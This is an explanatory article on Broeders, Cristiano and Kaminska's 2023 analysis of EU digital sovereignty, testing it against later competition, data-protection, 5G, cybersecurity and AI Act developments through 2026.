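# Dennis Broeders on European digital sovereignty and strategic autonomy

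## The 2023 article: its terms, argument and critics

Digital sovereignty is the umbrella term for the European Union's claim to authority and control over the data, technology and infrastructure on which it depends. The EU began using the language of sovereignty and autonomy in its digital policy around 2016, as the United States and China were becoming open rivals in technology. European firms and consumers rely on foreign chips, cloud services and platforms, yet the EU has become one of the world's most active regulators of digital technology. Foreign companies and governments have a reason to take its rules seriously because they want access to its market.

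*In search of digital sovereignty and strategic autonomy* (Broeders, Cristiano and Kaminska, 2023) examines whether the EU can become a geopolitical actor in technology without damaging its standing as a normative power, one whose influence abroad comes from its values and rules rather than force. Broeders and his co-authors are sceptical. They see tensions between the new ambition and the old role, which they attribute to the EU having considerable economic and regulatory power in digital matters but only a limited mandate in foreign policy.

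All three authors study security in cyberspace. Dennis Broeders is professor of Global Security and Technology at Leiden University and wrote *The public core of the internet* (2015), a book on internet governance. Fabio Cristiano, of Utrecht University, had written on hackers and sovereignty in Palestine. Monica Kaminska worked at the same Leiden institute as Broeders, and the three had published together in 2021 on automated cyber operations, according to Broeders's Leiden University profile.

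### The vocabulary

Strategic autonomy comes from defence policy, where it referred to building a European defence capacity. In 2016 the Council of the European Union, where national ministers meet, defined it as an ability to act "autonomously when and where necessary", but with partners whenever possible. That wording leaves open when autonomous action is necessary and which partners are available. In 2020 Josep Borrell, then the EU's chief diplomat, responded to questions about the concept in a long blog post. He extended it beyond security to finance and investment, and gave as an example an alliance to secure the rare earths and other raw materials that technology manufacturers need. Concern about such supply chains helped bring the term into digital policy.

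The European Commission, the EU's executive, has used the term "technological sovereignty" more readily than national leaders have. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen described it in 2020 as Europe's capability to "make its own choices, based on its own values, respecting its own rules". The EU's cybersecurity strategy of the same year listed many tasks under the term, from satellite communications and 5G networks to training a skilled workforce.

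Data sovereignty, a more specific term, means EU control over how others use EU citizens' data and, for industrial data, the ambition to lead in the data economy. Privacy has long been part of the EU's fundamental-rights agenda. Broeders and colleagues argue that it now also has a strategic purpose, most visibly in calls for data localisation, which means storing and processing Europeans' data on servers inside the member states.

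Lucenti, Bonnamy and colleagues (2026), in *‘Having Your (Digital) Cake and Eating It’*, describe the ambiguity of digital sovereignty as deliberate, because it let governments with different interests support the same goal. Wenzelburger and König (2024), in *Sending Signals or Building Bridges*, found that Commission officials and members of the European Parliament use the term more as a common denominator within the EU's decision-making system than as an idea aimed at the public.

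Ten years after the Council's definition, the EU still has no single definition of digital or technological sovereignty, according to Teevan, Pearson and Muscat's *Sovereignty in European international digital policy* (2026), although policymakers increasingly share two aims: fewer critical dependencies and a more competitive European industry. In June 2026 the Commission proposed a package of measures under the name of tech sovereignty. Its *Strengthening Europe’s Tech Sovereignty* defines the goal as an "ability to act independently in the digital world". Europe would depend less on foreign providers and have more of the most important technology, infrastructure and data in its own hands. The European Parliament had used the quoted phrase in 2020, according to *The Brussels Effect, European Regulatory Power and Political Capital*. Von der Leyen's formula of 2020 had put values and rules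 at the centre. The 2026 definition mentions neither, and the opening sentence of the Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) refers to a "global race for geoeconomic power". Broeders, Cristiano and Kaminska had described a drift in this direction in 2023.

### Authority, control and pooled sovereignty

The three authors draw on the political scientist Stephen Krasner to say what kind of sovereignty the EU could have. His *Sovereignty: Organised Hypocrisy* (1999) distinguishes four meanings of the word. International legal sovereignty is states' recognition of one another, and Westphalian sovereignty is the exclusion of outsiders from a state's internal authority. Domestic sovereignty concerns effective government within the state's borders. Interdependence sovereignty is a government's ability to control what crosses those borders, whether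 goods, people or ideas.

The four rest on a distinction between authority and control. Authority is a right, recognised by other actors, to engage in certain activities. An actor can gain control without such recognition, by brute force alone. States want authority and control to coincide, partly because a long loss of control may erode their authority. The distinction suits digital policy well, since a European regulator can hold undisputed authority over citizens' data but lack control of it if a foreign company stores the data under foreign law.

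Broeders, Cristiano and Kaminska read many digital sovereignty programmes as attempts to strengthen interdependence sovereignty, with a focus on control. The Russian and Chinese versions aim to control information flows inside the country and across its borders. The EU rejects that model but has also begun to speak of sovereignty over information and technology, and Broeders and colleagues see the similar language as a drawback in itself. Not everyone accepts sovereignty in this sense as the right frame. *Beyond sovereignty as authority*, a study of platform governance and semiconductors, treats digital sovereignty as a broad economic, societal and geopolitical project rather than a bid for political sovereignty or self-sufficiency. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since Broeders and colleagues also deny that strategic autonomy means self-sufficiency, but they would still insist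 that the project needs someone with the authority to carry it out.

In the EU, who holds that authority depends on the subject. Member states have transferred part of their authority to common institutions, which political scientists call pooled sovereignty. A government that gives up its separate trade policy loses authority, but the members together may gain more control over trade than any of them had alone. A transfer can also reduce control. In the Schengen area, member states gave up routine checks at their common borders, which left each government with less control over those borders.

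Pooling has gone furthest in the internal market, the EU's single market, where EU institutions have both authority (the recognised right to make rules) and control (the means to enforce them). The Common Foreign and Security Policy, by contrast, falls outside the community method, the ordinary procedure in which the Commission proposes laws and the Parliament and Council adopt them. Governments with different histories, locations and economic interests often fail to agree on a foreign policy position. Mark Eyskens, a former Belgian foreign minister, called Europe "an economic giant, a political dwarf, and a military worm". Broeders and his co-authors think this is perhaps too harsh, but their argument rests on a milder version of the same contrast.

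### Normative power Europe and the Brussels effect

Ian Manners's 2002 idea of normative power Europe is the best-known account of how the EU has influence despite having little military weight. Broeders and colleagues divide this power into two strands. One is protecting fundamental rights at home and abroad, and the other is championing free trade and technological progress. In internet policy, the strands combined in the European position that the internet should be free, open, accessible and secure.

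The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses a related term, the Brussels effect, for the spread of EU rules beyond Europe because companies and states want access to the EU's market. Many countries, for instance, introduced data protection laws similar to the EU's. The two ideas overlap, but normative power requires others to find European values attractive or at least legitimate, whereas the Brussels effect requires mainly a large market and institutions capable of regulating it. A loss of moral standing would therefore hurt normative power much more directly than the Brussels effect.

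Critics of Manners, among them Adrian Hyde-Price and Tuomas Forsberg, regard normative power largely as the EU's self-image, which hides political motives and the instrumental use of values. Broeders and colleagues don't try to refute them, but call the image contested and "self-constructed" and ask what happens to it. This is defensible, because a reputation can be useful even if it is flattering. But if the critics are right, geopolitical language would make the EU's existing interests harder to deny, rather than corrupt a disinterested power.

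### Three trends and two risks

The article's main argument is that the EU pursues its strategic aims in technology through market law where it can, because its strongest legal powers concern the market. Many of the threats that worry it concern security, however, and where it cannot use market law it has to ask national governments to follow. Broeders and his co-authors call the result geopoliticisation, meaning that a policy made for other purposes comes to serve rivalry between states. They identify three trends.

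- **Established internal market policies as instruments.** The Commission has brought many of its competition cases against large American technology companies. The authors read the choice of cases partly as a signal to those companies and to Washington.
- **Foreign-policy requirements on national markets.** In the 5G toolbox of 2020, the EU recommended that member states restrict high-risk suppliers of mobile networks. The decision to exclude a supplier remained a national one.
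- **Hybrid digital policies.** The name covers laws that combine market, fundamental-rights and geopolitical aims from the start, such as the AI Act, which was still a proposal when the authors wrote.

This grouping implies that the EU will have more influence in the first and third groups, where it legislates for the market, and will struggle in the second, where governments guard their powers over national security. Later events can test this prediction.

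Two risks follow. The first is strategic cacophony, a term the authors take from Hugo Meijer and Stephen Brooks's work on European defence. Here it means that member states' policies diverge widely where the EU sought a common strategy. The authors already saw some of this in national approaches to 5G suppliers and in the troubles of Gaia-X, a European cloud project. The second risk is that the EU could lose credibility as a model. Since the 1980s it has presented itself as a defender of liberal values and free markets, and restrictions on foreign technology conflict with that role. In 2020 Charlene Barshefsky, a former US trade representative, wrote in the *Financial Times* that American policymakers would have no choice but to treat the EU's agenda as a "strategic threat". European leaders deny that the agenda is protectionist.

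The article makes a stronger claim of tension between digital sovereignty and normative power in its abstract and introduction than in its conclusion. The abstract refers to "inherent tensions" between the two, and the introduction calls trade-offs inevitable. The conclusion allows that the aims can overlap productively, as when data protection defends a fundamental right and also signals a more assertive EU, and it locates the sharper conflicts in investment screening, 5G and chip subsidies. The article's own examples support this more careful claim. Tension with free trade recurs throughout them, but tension with fundamental rights is harder to find, and the evidence for it is mostly a forecast that the EU may stop using access to its market to promote rights elsewhere and use it for narrower interests.

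The article's method also limits what it can show. Broeders, Cristiano and Kaminska interpret speeches, strategies and laws, and treat the new terms as indicators of a changing role. They say that they do not offer a formal and systematic discourse analysis. They can show that a geopolitical reading of a given law is plausible and that politicians encouraged it, but not how common the language was or that it caused the policy.

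### The research note of 2022

The grouping of policies goes back to *Research seminar 'Digital Sovereignty'*, which EU Cyber Direct, a European cyber diplomacy project, held with Broeders's institute in March 2022. One session covered market and hybrid policies, and another covered foreign policy restrictions and investment. The papers appeared that December as a research note with eight contributors. The note, *Digital Sovereignty* (Broeders, Csernatoni and colleagues, 2022), has four main conclusions.

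The 2023 article reaches four conclusions. First, much of the talk of digital sovereignty and strategic autonomy has reinforced the EU's international reputation as a policy innovator. Second, strategic autonomy is a balance between independence and cooperation, which calls for closer coordination of the EU's digital policies and of its relations with like-minded countries, especially the United States. Third, with so many new laws on the way, the EU needs effective means of enforcement, and it should limit competition for technology funding among its members and with friendly countries. Fourth, the EU's legal structures make it very difficult to use internal market policies for geopolitical purposes.

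Two of these conclusions are in tension with the 2023 article. The last one considerably narrows the article's first trend. The article acknowledges this for competition law, where settled procedures leave little room for politics once the Commission has picked its cases. The conclusion about reputation seems to conflict with the article's warning about lost credibility. Both can be true if they concern different audiences or different qualities, since a government may admire the EU for writing the first law on a subject and still think the law protectionist. The article does not separate these two kinds of reputation, which makes its second risk less precise.

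### Are openness and sovereignty incompatible?

Lucenti and colleagues challenge the idea of inherent tension most directly. They compared the EU's narrative of digital connectivity, which favours open markets and links with other countries, with its narrative of digital sovereignty. They treat both as strategic narratives, stories that political actors tell to justify a policy. They used 64 texts, mostly from the Commission and mostly from von der Leyen's first term (2019–2024), with speeches by French and German leaders and documents on partnerships with countries outside the EU. Their study is qualitative, but it is closer to a systematic reading than anything in the 2023 article.

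Lucenti and colleagues found that the two narratives converged. Under von der Leyen's predecessor, Jean-Claude Juncker, connectivity had meant digital trade and, for a time, closer links with China. In 2019 the Commission began to call China a partner, a competitor and a "systemic rival", and connectivity increasingly meant cooperation with like-minded countries. Member states had associated sovereignty with autocratic regimes, but the pandemic and then Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 exposed Europe's dependence on foreign technology and made the term respectable. The Commission had already set the goal of a Europe "digitally sovereign in an interconnected world" in 2021. They conclude that the narratives are less incompatible than they seem, and that by the mid-2020s the EU appeared to have reconciled them.

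This is good evidence against the strongest version of the 2023 thesis. EU institutions can pursue both aims using the same vocabulary, and they did so for years without an obvious breakdown. But connectivity became compatible with sovereignty after it had narrowed from openness in general to openness towards trusted partners. That narrowing is much of what Broeders, Cristiano and Kaminska meant by pressure on the free-trade strand. Lucenti and colleagues say that the language of values in the EU's main infrastructure programme for third countries reflects a geopolitical power more than a normative one.

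Their finding is also limited by its sources, which are mostly Commission texts. These can show whether the Commission's story is consistent, but they offer little evidence of whether the 27 member states act on it, which is the issue in the first risk, or whether governments outside Europe believe it, which is the issue in the second. Lucenti and colleagues also leave open whether the EU has the resources and political will to match its words, and they note that the second von der Leyen Commission has turned towards deregulation, which could unsettle the balance again.

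### Policy change without the language

A 2024 special issue of the *Journal of European Public Policy* tests a different part of the argument, the link between words and policy. Its contributors, Camacho, Carver and colleagues (2024), studied the Digital Markets Act, industrial policy, internet standards, AI, digital finance, external relations, copyright, internet content and the cloud. In the introduction, *Digital sovereignty*, Falkner, Heidebrecht and colleagues (2024) report that policy moved towards more control in all nine areas, but the language moved towards digital sovereignty in only some.

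This result supports the 2023 article by confirming, with a wider range of methods, that the EU was tightening its control over the digital economy. But it also suggests that the new terms are an unreliable indicator of where this was happening, so a reading that starts from them will miss some of the change. Falkner and colleagues explain the gap by the trade-offs between ideas that politicians and officials face when they use the language of sovereignty, which differ by institution, policy area and country. This explanation is more favourable to Broeders, Cristiano and Kaminska, because politicians and officials would have little reason to avoid the word if using it had no drawbacks.

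One article in the issue deals directly with foreign policy, where Broeders, Cristiano and Kaminska (2023) expect the EU to be weakest. Carver's *More bark than bite* (2024) uses archives and interviews with senior figures to follow three policies between 2017 and 2022: the EU's toolbox for diplomatic responses to cyberattacks, its help for other countries in building cyber capacity, and the 5G toolbox. The discourse of digital sovereignty influenced comprehensive changes in the 5G process but failed to change the other two policies. On the whole, this supports the claim that the EU struggles to turn strategic language into foreign policy. The exception is awkward for Broeders and his co-authors because the 5G toolbox is their main example of the trend they consider most vulnerable, though it is also the only one of the three policies that works through rules for Europe's own market. Carver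 explains a change in policy at EU level, while the cacophony they feared arises later, when each government decides which suppliers to exclude.

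## Competition, data protection and 5G: market rules used for foreign policy

The Commission can fine companies under competition law, and national regulators can fine them under EU data protection law, without needing 27 governments to agree. Neither could order a government to keep the Chinese equipment maker Huawei out of its mobile networks, so Broeders and colleagues expect less of the EU's 5G policy.

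### Competition cases as signals

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids companies from abusing a dominant position. Dominance itself is legal. The Commission has to define a market, show that the company dominates it, and show that its conduct harmed competition. It can then fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

The Commission used Article 102 to fine Microsoft, Intel and Google, and it was investigating Amazon and Apple when the 2023 article went to press. Because the Commission had a wide range of possible cases to choose from, Broeders and colleagues think it is no coincidence that it chose so many against large technology companies.

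The choice of cases is weak evidence of a geopolitical motive, however. American companies dominate online search, app stores and online advertising, so an authority looking for dominant companies in these markets will find American ones. A US federal court also ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised parts of the market for advertising technology, five months before the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion for abuses in much the same business.

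Settled procedures limit the political use of competition law, a caveat the article takes from the competition-law scholar Giorgio Monti. Once it has opened a case, the Commission must put its objections to the company in writing, give it access to the evidence and hear its defence. The company can then appeal to the EU's courts, and some appeals succeed. In 2022 the General Court annulled a €1.06 billion fine on Intel because of flaws in the Commission's economic analysis. In September 2024 it annulled a €1.49 billion fine on Google over advertising contracts, days after the higher Court of Justice had upheld a €2.42 billion fine on the company for favouring its own shopping service. Anyone using such cases as diplomatic signals would have to wait years to learn whether the decisions survived appeal.

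Monti's objection is convincing for the finding of abuse, but less convincing for the size and timing of a fine. In March 2024 the Commission fined Apple more than €1.8 billion for preventing music-streaming apps from telling users about cheaper subscriptions elsewhere. Its usual calculation produced only about €40 million, and it added the rest as a lump sum for deterrence. In September 2025, according to press reports, the EU's trade commissioner delayed the Google decision for several days out of concern about relations with the United States. Neither episode suggests that the Commission invented an infringement, but the delay suggests that politics can restrain enforcement as well as prompt it, since a foreign government that sees a fine as political has a reason to lobby against it.

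### Data protection and the Schrems judgments

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016, applies to organisations anywhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. The maximum fine for the most serious breaches is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Broeders and colleagues compare the fines to foreign-policy sanctions, citing the $888 million fine that Luxembourg's regulator imposed on Amazon.

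A data protection fine can affect a company much as sanctions do, but the decision behind it is different. Governments impose sanctions to change another state's behaviour and can lift them as part of a deal, whereas a data protection authority punishes a breach of the law. EU law also requires the authority to be independent of its government. Its decisions can still affect rivalry between states. In May 2025, for example, Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly for transfers of Europeans' data to China that it found unlawful.

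The EU's Court of Justice sent the clearest message to a foreign government when it ruled on data transfers to the United States. Under EU law, companies can freely send personal data to another country if the Commission has decided that the country protects the data adequately. After Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy activist, complained about Facebook's transfers to the United States. The Court struck down the Safe Harbour arrangement on which such transfers relied in 2015 (*Schrems I*) and its successor, the Privacy Shield, in 2020 (*Schrems II*). It found that EU data lacked adequate protection from American intelligence agencies.

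Broeders and colleagues acknowledge that the judgments did not come from the Commission, but still count them as a clear signal from the EU institutions. They give this distinction too little weight. The Commission had negotiated both arrangements to keep data moving across the Atlantic, and the Court annulled the Commission's own decisions. The judgments did put pressure on Washington, but they were based on fundamental rights and went against the Commission's policy, so they fit normative power better than a geopolitical strategy.

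The Commission approved a third arrangement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023. It relies on an executive order in which President Biden limited American surveillance, and on a new American body that hears Europeans' complaints. In September 2025 the General Court rejected the first challenge to the framework, brought by Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, who appealed to the Court of Justice the following month. European judges can decide whether the protection is good enough, but only the American government can provide it, and a later president can revoke the executive order.

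The EU is also reconsidering how strict its own rules should be. In October 2026 national ministers agreed a position on simplifying the rules on data protection, privacy and cyber incident reporting, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

### The 5G toolbox and the national response

In January 2020 a group of national cybersecurity authorities, working with the Commission, published the 5G toolbox. It sets criteria for judging suppliers as well as equipment, because the authorities feared that a foreign government might use a supplier to spy on a network or disrupt it. Under these criteria, a supplier is riskier if it has "a strong link" with the government of a country outside the EU, if that country lacks legislative or democratic checks and balances, or if its government can put pressure on the company, including through the place of manufacture. The criteria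 don't mention China or Huawei, but Broeders and colleagues think they clearly refer to both.

The authorities recommended that member states restrict high-risk suppliers, exclude them from key assets such as core network functions, and avoid dependence on any single supplier. These were recommendations because the Treaty on European Union leaves national security as the "sole responsibility" of each member state. A government could accept the criteria and still conclude that Huawei met none of them.

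Governments used that freedom in different ways. Sweden's telecoms regulator barred Huawei from new 5G networks in October 2020, whereas Hungary's foreign minister had announced a year earlier that the company would help build his country's network. Germany, the EU's largest market, waited until July 2024 to agree with its operators that they would remove Chinese components from the network core by the end of 2026, with a deadline of 2029 for the software that manages antennas and transmission. In June 2023, the Commission counted 24 member states that had adopted or were preparing laws allowing them to restrict suppliers, but only ten that had imposed restrictions.

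The consequences for operators also vary. When the Estonian operator Elisa applied in 2022 to use Huawei equipment, the authorities judged the equipment a national security risk. Elisa went to court, and by March 2026 it had replaced most of its network equipment with Nokia's, according to Courthouse News. In Denmark, a court ordered the state in June 2026 to pay the operator TDC NET about $12 million for removing Huawei equipment, Xu reported in *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m for Huawei gear* (2026).

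This is good evidence for the article's claim that policies of this kind are "especially vulnerable" to strategic cacophony. Some variation was to be expected, since networks and threats differ from country to country. But Sweden and Hungary differed over policy towards China, and the toolbox gave nobody the power to settle that difference. The figures also show some convergence in legislation, since most governments acquired the legal means to act within three years, though far fewer used them.

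Investment screening has a similar structure. Under the framework that took full effect in October 2020, governments exchange information about foreign purchases that might threaten security, and the Commission can give an opinion, but the government of the country receiving the investment decides. Broeders and colleagues therefore expected national practice to differ. In December 2025, negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed on a revision that would require every member state, including those with no screening system, to screen investments in a common minimum set of sensitive sectors, including semiconductors and artificial intelligence. National governments would still make the final decision on each investment.

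### Making the toolbox binding

On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed a more centralised approach to network equipment. The new law would replace the Cybersecurity Act of 2019 and also cover suppliers to energy, transport and other critical sectors. The Commission could designate a foreign country as a cybersecurity concern and classify suppliers controlled by that country as high-risk. Those suppliers would automatically lose access to EU funding, standard-setting and public procurement, according to Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States’ Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026), and companies in critical sectors might have to remove equipment they had bought lawfully. Mobile operators would have at most 36 months after the list of high-risk suppliers is published to remove those suppliers' components from key parts of their networks, as Le Monde Informatique's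 *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) explains.

Governments objected to much of this. In May several asked the Council's lawyers whether the EU had the power to pass such a law. By July many wanted a greater role in decisions on suppliers and countries, according to a document that Tar describes in *EU govts want revised cybersecurity supply-chain rules to give them more control* (2026). They also proposed a more flexible deadline that would depend on the level of risk, the state of the network and the available alternatives, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers from 5G*. The chief executives of 17 operators warned that replacing equipment could use up money needed for 5G and 6G, as the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily reported in *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026).

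In June, China argued at the World Trade Organization that the proposal broke trade rules and asked the EU to delete or substantially amend the provisions on countries and suppliers, according to Global Times' *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026). China has an obvious interest in the outcome, but a complaint that the EU is undermining multilateral trade rules is the kind of damage to the EU's free-trade reputation that Broeders and his co-authors predicted.

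At the end of November, Politico reported that governments had dropped the power to designate countries because they feared economic retaliation from Beijing. The EU would keep the power to ban or remove equipment from individual companies (Kitson, *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security*, 2026) and would consider risks from foreign countries when assessing the security of whole sectors. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, objected that refusing to name adversaries could weaken the EU's geopolitical influence. The revision was still a proposal in early December 2026.

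### What a market legal basis can change

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) is based on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national laws for the sake of the internal market. The Commission justifies this by pointing to fragmented national rules on suppliers, which may leave some countries more vulnerable and put others at risk. This is close to an official admission of strategic cacophony, but the Commission is not neutral, because it must show fragmentation to use Article 114.

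Critics reply that the proposal's real subject is national security. Chambers' *Quo vadis CSA2*, a legal analysis, points out that the Court of Justice has accepted even marketing bans under Article 114 when they removed genuine obstacles to trade. The Court has not accepted the article as a basis for laws with a different essential object. The Commission would designate a country for posing a "serious and structural non-technical risk", a judgement more about foreign policy and intelligence than about technical standards.

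Both sides can find support in Elisa's case, which the Estonian court referred to the Court of Justice. In March 2026 Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, whose opinion advises the judges but doesn't bind them, proposed that member states may exclude equipment because its manufacturer threatens national security. But the decision must be proportionate, and general suspicion is not enough. The authorities have to assess how the operator will use the particular equipment. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-354/24* (2026), EU and national security interests converge here, because EU telecoms law already requires secure networks, and national authorities may draw on the EU's risk assessments. She added that operators have no general right to compensation unless the burden on them is disproportionately heavy.

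Chambers infer from the opinion that the EU cannot ban suppliers by category. This goes further than the opinion, which concerns decisions by a member state, and courts allow the EU legislature more discretion than a national authority. If the inference is right, though, the governments' retreat in November may have made the law easier to defend, even if they retreated because they feared China, because assessing companies one by one is closer to what the Advocate General asked for than blacklisting everything from one country.

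An internal-market basis would solve part of the problem. The Council can adopt such a law by qualified majority, whereas foreign policy usually requires unanimity, so one government friendly to Huawei could not block it. Unlike the toolbox, the law would bind all 27 countries. But the same governments have to agree to it first, and their relations with China influence how they negotiate. In 2020 their differences appeared after the EU had adopted its recommendations, when each government chose its own policy. In 2026 the differences emerged earlier and led to the removal of the most openly geopolitical part of the text. On this evidence the 2023 diagnosis holds, although a weaker but binding law might still do more than a strong recommendation.

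### A fine and an exclusion compared

Two cases illustrate the difference between authority and control. In the first, Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Meta €1.2 billion in May 2023 for continuing to send Facebook users' data to the United States after *Schrems II*. The second is Estonia's decision on Elisa's Huawei equipment.

Several bodies shared authority over the fine, and EU law set out how to resolve their disagreements. The Irish regulator led the investigation because Meta has its European headquarters in Dublin. It planned to order an end to the transfers without imposing a fine. Some regulators in other countries objected, so the matter went to the European Data Protection Board, which includes all the national regulators. The Board issued a binding decision that a fine was necessary. European control was less complete than this authority. Meta could appeal the regulator's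 decision but not ignore it, because it has users, revenue and a subsidiary in Europe. However, no European body controlled the American surveillance law that caused the breach. Two months later, the Data Privacy Framework gave Meta a new legal basis for the transfers.

Estonia had authority over the Huawei equipment, within limits that EU law sets and courts can review. It also had considerable control within its borders, because Elisa needed its authorisation and could buy from Nokia instead. If a neighbouring government had approved the same equipment, Estonia and the Commission could have complained, but there was no equivalent of the European Data Protection Board to overrule that government. The revised Cybersecurity Act would create some of that authority at EU level, and governments spent much of 2026 trying to limit how much.

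## The AI Act and the platform laws: rules with three purposes

The EU found it easier to present its rules for AI and online platforms as market regulation than to do so for network equipment. The AI Act, the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act (DMA) apply directly in every member state, and all three are based on treaty Article 114, which the Commission now wants to use against high-risk suppliers. Broeders and colleagues call these laws hybrid because they also protect fundamental rights and send a signal to foreign technology companies and their governments.

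The DSA deals with illegal goods and content, and requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks such as disinformation. The DMA lists what "gatekeepers", the companies that control access to large digital markets, must and must not do. The Commission said it aimed to protect users' fundamental rights and create a level playing field for business. Broeders and colleagues infer the geopolitical purpose from which companies the laws affect and from the wider talk of strategic autonomy. They conclude that controls on large American platforms will have the larger effect of signalling to the United States. The hybrid label fits the DMA least well, because that law is mainly about competition, although it also restricts how gatekeepers combine people's personal data.

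### The AI Act as a proposal

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems into four levels of risk according to their use. It would ban uses with unacceptable risk, such as social scoring by public authorities, because they would violate fundamental rights. Providers of high-risk systems, which include software for ranking job applicants, would have to meet safety and documentation requirements before selling them. Providers of limited-risk systems such as chatbots would have to make sure people knew they were dealing with a machine, and providers of the remaining systems would have no new duties.

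Broeders and colleagues call this the opposite of the American approach, which put innovation first and relied on voluntary standards and existing consumer protection. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who was then chairing the US National Security Commission on AI, rebuked the EU for not trying to become an "innovation partner to the U.S." His reaction shows that an influential American saw the proposal as a matter between states, but it is weaker evidence that the Commission intended it that way.

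The proposal also lacked the rules that now matter most to the leading American AI companies. The Council and the Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT and Gemini, according to the European Parliament's guide *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The 2023 article therefore found a signal to big technology companies in a draft whose heaviest duties fell on anyone selling high-risk software, including many European firms.

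Concern for European industry nearly weakened the new chapter. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were promising developers. Governments could thus use digital sovereignty to argue for lighter regulation as well as for stricter control of foreign companies. The three governments won some concessions, but the final law kept binding duties.

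### Duties on general-purpose models

The EU adopted the AI Act on 13 June 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August. Since 2 August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Some of these duties do not apply to certain open-source models.

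Providers of the most capable models have further duties because these models could cause large-scale harm, which the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk if training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Providers must test these models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. Only the Commission can enforce the chapter, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its enforcement began on 2 August 2026, as EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reported.

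Independent experts drafted a voluntary code of practice on how providers can meet these duties, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that had signed it by early August 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A company that refuses must still comply with the law and show its compliance in another way. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI set out in July 2026 how its safety, security and transparency work matched the code.

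The chapter serves all three purposes more clearly than the 2021 proposal did. Providing information to companies that build on a model helps the market, and the duties on systemic risk protect safety and fundamental rights. The Commission's supervision gives the EU direct authority over a small group of companies, most of them American. However, the criteria concern a model's capabilities, not its country of origin, and Mistral has to follow the same rules.

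The contrast with American policy has lasted. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball describes this as a continuation of self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) draws the same contrast with Europe. Meta had earlier rejected the EU's code, which is also voluntary but is backed by a law under which the Commission can impose fines.

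### What the 2026 amendment changed

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed to simplify the AI Act through a "digital omnibus", a law that amends several others at once. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). The Council followed on 29 June, and the amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before many of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The table lists the main changes in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and the main purpose of each.

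| Subject | Change | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | Start moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 | Market |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Start moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 | Market |
| Machinery | AI requirements to move into the machinery law by 2 August 2028 | Market |
| Marking of AI-generated content | Systems already on sale got four more months, until 2 December 2026 | Market |
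| Staff knowledge of AI | Employers must support it and no longer have to ensure it | Market |
| Sexual images of real people without consent, and child sexual abuse material | Ban on AI systems that produce them, from 2 December 2026 | Fundamental rights |
| Sensitive personal data | More companies may use it to find and correct bias | Fundamental rights, at some cost to privacy |
| AI products of large model developers and platforms | Supervision moves from national authorities to the Commission's AI Office | Market, with a geopolitical effect |

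The official reason for the delays was that companies could not yet know how to comply. Two European standards bodies were supposed to turn the high-risk requirements into technical standards by April 2025, but they missed that deadline and a later one in August. According to the European Parliament's guide, they had published one of these standards, on quality management, by October 2026. The explanation is credible, but it doesn't support the claim in the amendment's preamble that simplification would leave the level of protection unchanged. If a biased system rejects a job applicant in 2027, the applicant will lack safeguards that the original timetable would have provided.

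The amendment loosened the duty on staff knowledge, which had applied in its stricter form since February 2025, so *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, is wrong to state that nothing already in force was rolled back. Critics of the Act wanted much larger changes. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU gave itself more time without correcting excessive demands on high-risk systems.

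American pressure may have contributed to the delays, but it is hard to separate from pressure within Europe. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause. The amendment also left unchanged the timetable for the rules on general-purpose models, which weigh most on American developers. This suggests that the Commission's aim was not to satisfy Washington.

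The transfer of powers to the AI Office is the change closest to the 2023 article's idea of a geopolitical purpose. The Office now supervises most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same developer or another company in its group. It also supervises AI built into the very large platforms and search engines that the DSA covers. The preamble justifies this by the need for coherent enforcement and doesn't mention rivalry with other states. But in practice, the change concentrates European authority in Brussels over the largest AI companies.

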